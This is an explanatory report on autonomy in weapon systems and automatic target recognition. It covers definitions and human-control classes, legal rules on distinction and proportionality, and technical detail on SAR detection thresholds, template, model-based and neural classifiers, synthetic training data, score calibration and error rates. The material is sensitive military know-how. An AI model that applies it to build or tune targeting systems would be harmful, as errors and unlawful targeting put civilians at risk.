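# Autonomy and automatic target recognition in weapon systems: architecture, human control and accountability

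## What autonomy in a weapon is and what its architecture includes

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades against missiles that arrive too fast for people to react. Similar functions now appear on drones and other unmanned systems. An unmanned system consists of a vehicle with no crew aboard and its control station, data links, sensors and any weapons. Many of these systems carry automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Recognition alone does not make a weapon autonomous, because a drone can label every vehicle in view and still need a person's approval to fire.

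### The engagement sequence

Military planners break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something of possible interest. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding to attack it with a particular weapon at a particular moment. Engaging means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking what the attack did.

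Software can take over any of these steps while people keep the others. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even a single step can be divided, so that during "find" one program may gather the imagery, another may analyse it, and a third may flag objects as hostile. They also argue that the choice of step matters as much as the amount of autonomy. Software that follows a vehicle a person has already identified worries them much less than software that picks out the vehicle for a person to follow. This seems right, because a tracking error usually loses the target, whereas an error at the start puts the wrong object into the sequence and carries through to every later step.

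Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) took the same approach in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, when they compiled a dataset of 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found that people use "autonomy" for three different things: how far a human takes part, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which functions the machine performs alone. They organised their study around functions because they judged that self-navigation raises few legal or ethical problems, while self-targeting raises many.

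A system's sophistication is a poor guide to its danger. A landmine follows one rule, detonating if the weight on it falls within a certain range, and no person takes part in the decision. An aircraft that plans its own route around bad weather runs far more capable software, but that software may have no connection to its weapons. A drone can therefore take off, navigate, hold formation and land by itself while a person makes every firing decision.

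### Three classes of weapon autonomy

Most debates use the classes of weapon autonomy in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the White House told the Pentagon to review in mid-2026. The classes are based on target selection, which the Department defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

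A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find candidate targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. An autonomous weapon system also selects targets itself. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can intervene and halt engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because nobody has to approve its attacks.

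Much then depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets or a model of tank does not count. An operator who sends a weapon against the tanks now crossing a certain bridge has therefore selected a specific target group, but one who sends it against any tank of that model has not.

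Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a borderline case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The Department's definition sets no time or distance limit that would settle whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The swarm is semi-autonomous if the scattered tanks still count as the selected group. Otherwise, it has become autonomous in mid-flight, without any change to its hardware or code.

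A weapon's class can also depend on how its crew uses it. The Department counts some homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker has only the selected targets in view when it switches on.

### Why "in, on and out of the loop" is too coarse

A popular shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a person "in the loop" needs human input at some stage. A weapon with a person "on the loop" runs by itself while someone watches and can step in. When the person is "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. The first two categories correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes.

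The shorthand gives the human one position for a whole weapon and a whole mission, but that position can change. The crew that fires a lock-on-after-launch missile takes part fully before launch and not at all afterwards. Missile defence batteries such as the American Patriot have one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the system fires unless the operator aborts, and the choice of mode depends on the threat. With some drones, the human's position changes without anyone choosing it at that moment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, which covers only the final stretch of an attack. Some Ukrainian manufacturers, including TAF Drones, sell it as a fallback for when jamming cuts the radio link, so a person is in the loop until the link fails.

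The term "on the loop" also doesn't specify how long the supervisor has to intervene. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets and missiles. The crew can override the system or switch it off, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the system has to act too fast for anyone to authorise or supervise a particular shot. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away.

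A weapon can be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every engagement. The Altius could plausibly count as autonomous based on its capability, but it is semi-autonomous based on how its users reportedly operate it. Anyone who labels it therefore has to specify whether the label describes capability or use.

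### Two old examples: Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft at close range. According to a US Navy description quoted in Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. These steps cover essentially the whole engagement sequence.

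Most people find Phalanx tolerable because of its target profile, the set of measurable features that a system treats as marking a target. The control system engages only objects that are getting closer, whose predicted path ends at the ship, and whose speed falls between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. These checks do not identify the object, and weapons of this type seldom carry the "identification, friend or foe" equipment that queries an approaching aircraft by radio. The profile works because very few harmless things fly at high speed straight towards a warship. That assumption is weaker on land. The land-based version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship's version can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

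A commander decides when to activate Phalanx, an automatic air defence system, and can stop it at any time. The first such system, the Mark 56, dates from the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where its forces had suppressed air defences with radar-seeking missiles and decoy drones. After launch, Harpy flies to a preset area by satellite coordinates or a programmed route, turns on a seeker that picks up radar emissions, and attacks the source. A later version, Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours and is programmed to switch to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones.

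According to Saxon, the last human decision with Harpy is the decision to launch. The operator chooses an area and a type of emitter but not a specific radar, so the weapon is autonomous under the US definition. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when its weapons acquire targets, but its promotional material described Harpy as operating autonomously and attacking emitters over many hours. The statement might fit the Harop, a successor with a mode in which a person supervises and can abort the attack, but not the company's own description of Harpy.

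Both profiles are narrow, and neither requires what a reader today would call artificial intelligence. The weapons differ in where and when they select a target. Phalanx reacts within seconds to an object approaching the people who switched it on. Harpy may select a radar hours after launch, over territory its operators cannot see, and what is next to the radar may have changed since launch.

Offensive weapons of this sort were rare in 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen found four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. American, German and British projects had been cancelled, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about autonomous targeting. The list has since grown. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and engage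 targets without an operator.

### The dispute over definitions

The US definition is an instance of what Lundgren and Wood call the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch share in substance. The ICRC speaks of autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting targets (which includes searching for, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them. An advantage of this view is that one can apply it by looking at what a weapon does. Its drawback is its breadth, since it covers radar-seeking missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, although the US directive expressly exempts mines from its own rules.

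Britain used to define autonomy much more strictly than the standard view does. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Neither Phalanx nor Harpy comes close to meeting that definition, so the Ministry could state in the same document that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the Ministry shaped the definition to permit this statement. In 2022 the Ministry softened the wording, but its definition remained stricter than the standard view.

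A strict definition of autonomy is defensible because a broad one groups together systems that differ in how predictable they are. A crew that knows the rules inside Phalanx can predict what it will do. When a system works out its own course of action, people may be able to predict its overall activity but not its individual acts. Boulanin and Verbruggen object on practical grounds that nobody has found a reliable way to measure where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins.

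Lundgren and Wood also object in principle to a strict definition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022. Their objection is that if a weapon must be able to rewrite its own behaviour in the field to count as autonomous, no state could test it adequately, so every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition and the debate would be settled in advance. This is a sound warning about definitions in general, but it seems too harsh as a reading of Taddeo and Blanchard, whose text says that a system "may also" be able to change its own rules. They require the ability to change internal states in pursuit of a goal, which a good deal of ordinary software has.

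Lundgren and Wood propose a modular definition. Its base covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets after activation with no human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes attack dogs and human soldiers, which the standard wording technically includes. "If properly functioning" keeps a weapon under the rules even while it is broken. Users then add whatever their purpose requires: the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon moves or works in a swarm.

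This would help two people who don't realize they are discussing different weapons. It is less clear that it would help negotiators, who would have to agree on the modules and would presumably have the same disagreements as before. One version of the template also replaces "identify, select, and engage" with whichever functions the user lists. Under a literal reading, a missile with only automatic tracking could then qualify as an autonomous weapon system.

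A group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still fits this description if a human operator set the target's parameters. Without that clause, defenders of a weapon like Harpy could argue that it falls outside the description because a person programmed it.

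States argued for a decade over the word "lethal". China, Russia, the United States, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that insisted on keeping it, while France argued for a broad description, with prohibitions in a separate part of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the agreed definition refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the definition much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. In November, states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

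### From law to architecture

Whichever definition applies, the lawfulness of an attack depends on the law of armed conflict, mainly on three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit.

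A target profile covers part of the first rule at best. A radar emission is evidence that a radar is operating, but it carries no information about who lives nearby. People have to make the remaining judgements, either before launch or while the weapon is in the air. The system's design largely determines when they make them and how much they know at the time.

That design is the system's architecture. It defines which component performs each function, the interfaces between components, and each component's authority, meaning what it may do without approval. Two drones with identical cameras, processors and warheads have different architectures if the recognition software on one can send a firing command and the software on the other can only send a marked image to the control station.

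One design choice is whether the recognition software runs on the ground or aboard the vehicle. If it runs on the ground, an operator can look at the same data as the software, but recognition depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. If it runs aboard the vehicle, recognition can continue if the link is lost, but the operator may see little or nothing of what the software found.

Weapon systems also differ in what may trigger the weapon. The command can come from a person's approval of one target, a rule that a person approved in advance, or the software's own selection of a target within a given area and period. All three are forms of authorisation, but they leave very different amounts of judgement for the moment of attack.

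Designers must also decide in advance who can stop the weapon and what happens if that person loses contact with it. Existing systems handle this differently. Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, reportedly shuts down when the unmanned vehicle carrying it loses contact with its remote operator, whereas a drone with last-mile autonomy as a fallback continues its attack after losing contact.

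The last part of the architecture is the record the system keeps. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its strike missions. Video of such a strike would look much the same either way, so to settle the question an investigator would need a log of what the software detected and what, if anything, the operator approved.

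## How automatic target recognition works

Automatic target recognition reduces sensor data to a short list of labelled objects. A radar or camera image contains millions of values, and nearly all of them describe empty ground, sea or sky. The software discards most of these early, then closely analyses the few areas that might contain a target.

A well-documented example is Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP, a system unconnected to any weapon that the American defence research agency DARPA developed in the 1990s. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes how it was to handle radar images from unmanned aircraft such as Global Hawk, which would cover 140,000 square kilometres a day. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce a target report within five minutes, a task that typically took seven analysts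 and a supervisor about thirty. The software in a weapon goes through broadly the same stages, but with less computing power and sometimes without analysts.

### From sensor frame to target report

SAIP works on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. A SAR sensor sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from many points along its path, which gives a much sharper image than its small antenna could produce from one spot. SAR works at night and through cloud. The images look strange to people because metal corners show up as bright points and a grainy pattern called speckle covers everything.

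Preprocessing turns the raw echoes into an image, corrects for the aircraft's motion and matches each pixel to a location on the ground. Camera-based systems need similar corrections, such as removing lens distortion. An error at this stage can cause the system to identify an object correctly but record it in the wrong location.

Next, SAIP's detector picks out spots with high radar contrast and cuts a small image, or chip, around each one. Designers intentionally let detectors of this kind pass many false alarms, because later stages can reject a false alarm but can't recover a target that the first stage missed. Novak, Owirka and Netishen, in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, found that their first stage needed a low threshold to catch most of the targets, which produced a high density of false alarms for the later stages to reduce.

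SAIP then measures each candidate's length, width and diameter and scores how much it resembles a target. Other modules add scores based on context, such as whether the object was there in an earlier image, whether it looks like ordinary man-made clutter, and whether it belongs to a group arranged like a military unit. The software weights and combines these scores, ranks the candidates and passes the best ones to the classifier. The classifier compares each chip with the target types in its library and returns the best match with a confidence value.

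SAIP analyses still images, but a video or infrared system sees the same object many times. Its tracker predicts where each object should appear in the next frame, searches for a detection near that point, and corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed. Tracking also lets the system accumulate evidence about the object's class, but the frames are far from independent. Five frames from the same second show the object from almost the same angle and under the same netting, so whatever misled the classifier in the first frame will probably mislead it in the other four. If each frame favours "tank" over "truck" by three to one, a system that treats the five as independent will multiply the odds to 3^5, or 243 to one, which is much too confident. Trackers can also confuse two vehicles that pass close to each other, and then the label for one moves to the other.

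Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors. A radar can show a vehicle's metal structure through cloud, and an infrared camera can show whether its engine is warm. The system can merge the data before classifying the object, or classify the object separately with each sensor and merge the results. Merging the results is easier to check but loses detail. With either method, the sensors' measurements of the object's position have to match, or the system may combine the heat of one vehicle with the radar outline of another. Agreement between two kinds of sensor is usually better evidence than agreement between successive frames, since a single cause is less likely to mislead both sensors, although a good decoy can still do so.

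Finally, the system has to declare a target or reject the object as unknown. It normally requires a minimum score or closeness of match to declare a target. Raising that minimum causes the system to reject more real targets as unknown, and lowering it causes the system to declare more harmless objects as targets. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse, and engineering alone can't settle that. In SAIP, a declared target goes to an analyst, who sees the label, the confidence value, the chip and the stored images that matched best, and who can order a second, sharper radar pass. In an autonomous weapon, the same declaration can lead directly to an attack, so the minimum score becomes part of the target profile.

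### Detection, classification, recognition and identification

Detection, classification, recognition and identification describe increasing levels of detail. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification puts it in a broad category, such as vehicle or building. Recognition narrows it to a type, such as a tank, and identification to a model, such as a T-72.

Writers use these terms differently, though. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "classification" for everything after detection, including telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. "Automatic target recognition" refers to the whole process, and engineers use "classifier" for software that assigns a label at any level.

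Distinguishing between similar targets requires higher image resolution. Novak and colleagues concluded that SAIP needed a resolution of half a metre or better to tell its set of military vehicles apart reliably. A sensor can therefore detect a vehicle at distances where its identification of the model would be little better than a guess. A claim about a system's range or accuracy is hard to interpret unless it specifies the level of discrimination, such as detection or identification.

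"Identification" can also mean, in military use, establishing whose side an object is on. Both Russia and Ukraine operate T-72s, so a system can correctly classify a tank as a T-72 without establishing which side it belongs to.

### How a radar detector sets its threshold

A radar image consists of resolution cells, the smallest patches the sensor can distinguish. The detector compares the power in each cell with a threshold. Choosing the threshold is hard because backgrounds such as forest, tarmac and rough sea return very different amounts of power.

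If the background power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the usual textbook assumption, the probability that noise alone exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/μ). For a false-alarm probability of one in a million, t has to be −μ ln(10^−6), or about 13.8μ. The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* show that if the designers get μ wrong, the actual false-alarm probability is the intended one raised to the power of the assumed mean divided by the true mean. If the background is twice as strong as they assumed, that exponent is one half, and one false alarm in a million cells becomes one in a thousand.

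Cell-averaging constant false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection avoids this by measuring the background separately for each cell. It averages the power in N reference cells near the cell under test, usually skipping the immediate neighbours because some of the target's energy may have leaked into them. It then multiplies the average by a constant to set a threshold, and reports a detection if the power in the cell under test exceeds it.

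The constant follows from the false-alarm probability that the designers want. Let Z be the sum of the N reference cells, and let the threshold be T times Z. For a given Z, the probability that noise in the cell under test exceeds the threshold is e^(−TZ/μ). But Z is random too, so this has to be averaged over all its possible values. Z is the sum of N independent exponential variables, and each of them contributes a factor of 1/(1 + T). The overall probability is therefore:

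Pfa = (1 + T)^(−N)

The mean μ has dropped out. The false-alarm rate stays the same however strong the background is, which gives the method its name. Solving for T gives Pfa^(−1/N) − 1. Since the average is Z divided by N, the multiplier for the average is N times as large:

multiplier = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1)

For N = 16 and Pfa = 10^−6, the term Pfa^(−1/N) is 10^(6/16), or about 2.371. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 16 gives 21.9. A cell must therefore be about 22 times as bright as the average of its 16 reference cells to count as a detection.

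This is well above the 13.8 that would be enough if the background level were known exactly. An average of 16 cells is only a rough estimate, and the extra margin covers cases where the estimate is too low. With 32 cells the multiplier drops to 17.3. The margin also makes the detector miss some real targets, an effect engineers call CFAR loss. For a target whose signal averages 100 times the noise, the formulas from Purdue University give a detection probability of 81% with 16 reference cells, compared with 87% for a perfectly known background.

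Adding more reference cells isn't always an improvement. Zhou and colleagues point out that a wide window may take in both a field and the edge of a wood, so that its average describes neither. Levanon notes in *Radar Principles* that a strong object among the reference cells can also mask the target. If one of the 16 cells contains a second vehicle 100 times as bright as the background, the average rises about sevenfold and the threshold goes from 22 to 158 times the background. Two vehicles of that brightness could therefore hide each other. Some variants of CFAR reduce the problem by ranking the reference cells by brightness and using a value near the middle, which one bright neighbour hardly changes.

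Even a false-alarm probability of one in a million produces many false detections over a large area. At a resolution of one metre, the 140,000 square kilometres that Global Hawk was to cover in a day contain 140 billion cells, so noise alone would cause about 140,000 false detections a day, or one per square kilometre. Real scenes add more, because no single statistical distribution fits harbours, mountains and the edges of cities. The false-alarm rate covers only noise, so a tractor that stands out from its field is a correct detection, which the classifier then has to identify as a tractor.

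### Templates, models and neural networks

Template matching is the simplest way to classify a detection. SAIP stored 72 templates for each vehicle type, one for roughly every five degrees around it, and each template was an average image of the vehicle from that angle. The software subtracted each template from the chip pixel by pixel, averaged the squared differences, and chose the template with the lowest average. Since the chip might be slightly off-centre, the software also tried shifts of up to 12 pixels in each direction. Ten vehicle types therefore required comparing 720 templates in 625 positions, or 450,000 comparisons per chip. Novak and colleagues made the process thirty times faster by first running a coarse classifier that picked the five most likely types and estimated which way the vehicle was facing.

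Template matching requires measured images of the target from all sides, taken by a similar sensor at a similar viewing angle. These are hard to get for an enemy's newest vehicle. The result is easy to inspect, because an analyst can put the chip beside the best-matching template and see where they differ. Adding a target class means measuring the new vehicle and storing its templates. The old templates don't change, but engineers should check that images of other vehicles aren't wrongly matched to the new ones. The method works poorly when the target itself changes. When tested on a T-72 with fuel drums on its rear, which the tank used to make the templates lacked, SAIP's classifier rejected 39 of 255 images as unknown. Accounting for turned turrets and open hatches requires many more templates.

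Model-based matching replaces the stored images with a three-dimensional model of the target and a calculation of how it would appear to the sensor. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used this approach. Diemunsch and Wissinger describe the core of MSTAR as a loop of hypothesis and test. The software might start by assuming that the object is a T-72 facing north-east with its turret turned to the left. It predicts the radar signature of such a tank, compares it with the corresponding features extracted from the image, and searches for a hypothesis that fits better. Murphy, Rodriguez and Peterson (2013) describe a similar method for photographs, which projects a 3-D model of a truck onto the image and searches for the rotation, scale and position that fit best.

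The designers need a good simulation of the sensor and a 3-D model of each target class, including its surface materials if the sensor is a radar. They don't need a measured image of every pose. The system can display its hypothesis, the features it predicted and the features it found, which gives the designers an unusually detailed record to inspect afterwards. *Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR* (Keydel, Williams and colleagues, 1999) refers to an "inherent traceback" in MSTAR's predictor. Every predicted feature comes from a calculation on the 3-D model, so an engineer can in principle trace a bad match to a particular part of the vehicle. However, the search is slow, and any mistake in the model, such as a missing side skirt, becomes a mistake in the prediction.

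A neural network learns to recognize targets from labeled images instead of using templates or an explicit model. It passes each image through many layers of filters and produces one number for each target class. During training, an algorithm compares this output with the correct label and slightly adjusts the filters' numerical weights to reduce the error. After many passes through the training images, the filters respond to whatever patterns separate the classes. Nobody specifies these patterns, so they might include features of the background, such as the kind of field where the tanks were parked, as well as features of the target, such as the shape of a gun barrel.

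A network needs labelled images in advance, often thousands of them, that cover the variation it will meet in use. Afterwards, engineers can examine the training images and the weights, and produce heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. This is less informative than comparing a template with a chip, because no single step in the network corresponds to a reason for the label. Adding a class requires new labelled images and further training. Engineers must then retest all the old classes, because the training changes weights that every class depends on. Zhou and colleagues describe the extreme case, "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses its earlier classes while learning new ones.

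### How learned classifiers took over

In the 1970s and 1980s, radar researchers mainly studied the physics of radar echoes and the statistics of backgrounds, and this work produced constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. From the 1990s, experts designed features by hand, such as measures of texture or the pattern of a vehicle's bright points, and fed them to fairly simple classifiers. Neural networks replaced most of these methods in the 2010s, once researchers had enough computing power, better training algorithms and shared collections of labelled images.

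The most important of those collections came from MSTAR. The programme aimed to develop model-based recognition, but its most lasting product has been its public set of radar images, now used mainly to train and test neural networks. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, methods from 2001 to 2015 correctly classified between 90% and 97% of the standard MSTAR test images. A network called A-ConvNets reached 99.1% in 2016, and the best result from 2025 is 99.95%.

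The networks' lead is real, but the test is easy. The training and test images show the same ten types of vehicle from elevations only two degrees apart, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such high scores often reflect tuning to the dataset. The scores therefore don't establish how accurate the networks would be in the field. Still, the networks had a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Experts had to design features by hand for each kind of target, whereas the same network design can learn to recognize ships or tanks if someone supplies the images.

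Newer systems still use the older ideas. CFARnet, for example, is a neural detector trained to keep its false-alarm rate constant, and other networks take the positions of a vehicle's main radar reflections as an extra input.

### Foundation models and synthetic training data

Labelled military images remain scarce, and much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to reduce the need for them. One approach uses foundation models, large networks trained on huge, varied and mostly unlabelled image collections and then adapted to particular tasks.

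In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025), Inkawhich of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether models trained on photographs from the web also work on radar images. Inkawhich used each model unchanged to convert images into lists of numbers, then gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar list. Across ten vehicle-recognition tasks, a standard version of Meta's DINOv2 averaged 29.5% accuracy, and a version of its successor DINOv3 with nearly seven billion parameters averaged only 34.4%. In one task, where the training images were simulated and the test images real, DINOv2 grouped images by whether they were simulated rather than by vehicle.

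Inkawhich then continued DINOv2's training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images, and average accuracy rose to 61.6%. Adding 68,000 more from a large new collection of vehicle images raised it to 79.6%. Some of the second gain must come from familiarity, because seven of the ten tasks use the same collection. But accuracy also rose from 59.5% to 72.9% on the task with simulated training images, which doesn't use that collection, so the model apparently learned something general about radar images of vehicles.

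To add a new target class, developers can often leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it. Inkawhich estimates that this takes tens to hundreds of labelled images per class instead of thousands. The system is no easier to inspect, though, and the foundation model adds a second, much larger set of training images to worry about.

*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published results of 115 foundation models relevant to radar images, including vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image. The models designed specifically for radar did not significantly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite and aerial imagery. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the shortage of public, labelled radar data.

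The other approach is to create synthetic training data. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military image sets are small because the equipment is restricted and many scenes are rare. Developers have traditionally added images by rendering 3-D models in varied poses, lighting and surroundings, and they now use image generators as well. For *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), researchers collected 2,000 background pictures from the web and used them to make 20,000 artificial thermal scenes.

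Detectors trained on artificial images often do much worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces this gap to differences in the objects' appearance, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. More varied artificial data can narrow the gap. For *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), a French study with co-authors from the defence ministry, Camus, Monteux and colleagues downloaded ready-made 3-D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles and used them to simulate 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. During training they randomly varied the resolution, background, noise and target position, and added small disturbances calculated to mislead the network.

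The resulting classifiers labelled 86% of the real MSTAR images correctly without training on any of them. Simulating each view on 30 different ground surfaces raised this to 87%, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it. This is far below the 99% that networks reach after training on real images, and the team had the advantage of knowing the MSTAR radar's characteristics. Still, the result is strong for vehicle models downloaded from the internet, and it suggests that a military could train a usable classifier for a vehicle it has never measured.

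In a sense this is also model-based matching, except that it uses the 3-D model during training instead of during recognition. This makes the classifier faster, but an analyst no longer gets a predicted signature to compare with the image.

### What a score of 0.95 means

Whatever the method, the output is usually a label, a location and a score, such as "truck", a set of coordinates and 0.95. The score may not mean that there is a 95% chance the object is a truck, though many readers would take it that way.

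A neural network usually produces the score with a function called softmax. The network gives each class a raw number. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do. However, the calculation does not compare the scores with how often the network is right.

Suppose a network has two classes, "truck" and "tank", and the raw number for "truck" is 2.94 higher than the one for "tank". The score for "truck" is then 1/(1 + e^(−2.94)), or 0.95. Doubling all the raw numbers raises that score to 0.997. The higher number in each pair is still higher, so every label stays the same and the network makes exactly as many mistakes as before. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and produce very different confidence scores.

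A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers. Out of 1,000 objects with a score of 0.95, about 950 should have the right label. If only 800 do, the network is overconfident. Engineers can correct this with a separate set of labelled images not used in training. They often divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. In the two-class example, dividing by about 2.1 turns 0.95 into 0.80.

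The correction may not hold for images unlike those used to make it. If engineers calibrate a network on summer images in which half the vehicles are tanks, its scores may be badly off in snow, or in a town where nearly every vehicle is civilian. Scores can also mislead when an object is outside the library, because softmax distributes a total of 1 among the classes the network knows. If those classes are "truck" and "tank", a combine harvester's two scores must add up to 1, and one of them may well be 0.95. Some systems add a separate test for unfamiliar objects. Template matchers can reject anything that fits no template well, but they also make mistakes. In its test on the sharpest conventional images, SAIP's classifier labelled 37 of 244 images of a Humvee, which was not in its library, as an armoured personnel carrier.

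### Why "truck" does not settle whether an attack is lawful

Even if the score is perfectly calibrated and the object really is a truck, attacking it may still be unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if attacking it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck normally qualifies if it is carrying shells to a gun battery but not if it is carrying flour to a bakery, and the two may look identical in the sensor data. A red cross painted on the roof would also affect whether the truck may be attacked, but a radar image would not show it.

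Designers choose the classes in a target library, so including an object doesn't make it a lawful target, and a result of "unknown" doesn't mean an object is civilian. In the SAIP tests, the M548 cargo carrier was one of the targets, but the correct answer for the M35, an army truck, was "unknown" because it wasn't in the library. The ten MSTAR vehicles include the D7, a bulldozer.

Better sensors and more context can help establish whether a target is lawful. A system that has tracked a truck from an ammunition depot has evidence about the truck's use that no single image contains. Labels are also stronger evidence for some classes than for others. Tanks are military by nature, so a correct "tank" label is strong evidence of a lawful target, although attackers must still spare a crew that is surrendering. For trucks, pickups, small boats and people, the label is weak evidence. Additional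 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a score of 0.95 for "person" does not reduce that doubt.

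## How often target recognition is wrong, and why

A manufacturer that advertises "95% accuracy" could mean that its software finds 95% of the tanks in an area, that 95% of the objects it reports as tanks really are tanks, or that it labels 95% of a set of test images correctly. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. All three also vary with the place, season and enemy's behaviour, so no single error rate describes a system in all conditions.

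### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the software reports. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that this number is of little use by itself, because software that reported a target at every pixel would find every real target. Engineers therefore pair it with a false-alarm rate, which they may give per square kilometre, per hour or per video frame, or as a share of the harmless objects in view. If a drone's software produces one false alarm per ten square kilometres and the drone searches 500 square kilometres an hour, the operator gets 50 false alarms an hour.

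These figures depend on how the testers count. If the software mistakes a rock for a vehicle in video at 30 frames per second, they can record one false alarm in total or 30 for every second the error lasts. They must also decide whether detecting a civilian truck of the same model as a military one is a false alarm. And they may choose not to count misses of vehicles that are mostly hidden or under camouflage netting, in which case the detection rate leaves out the targets an enemy has tried hardest to hide.

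A confusion matrix sets out the results in full, with a row for what each object was and a column for what the software reported. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, and the software detects 95% of the tanks and misreads 1% of the civilian vehicles as tanks:

| | Reported as a tank | Not reported as a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks (20) | 19 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles (10,000) | 100 | 9,900 |

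The top row gives the detection probability of 95%. Someone deciding whether to fire needs the first column, where only 19 of the 119 vehicles reported as tanks are tanks, or 16%. The software labelled 99% of all the vehicles correctly, but software that never reported a tank would be right about 99.8% of them.

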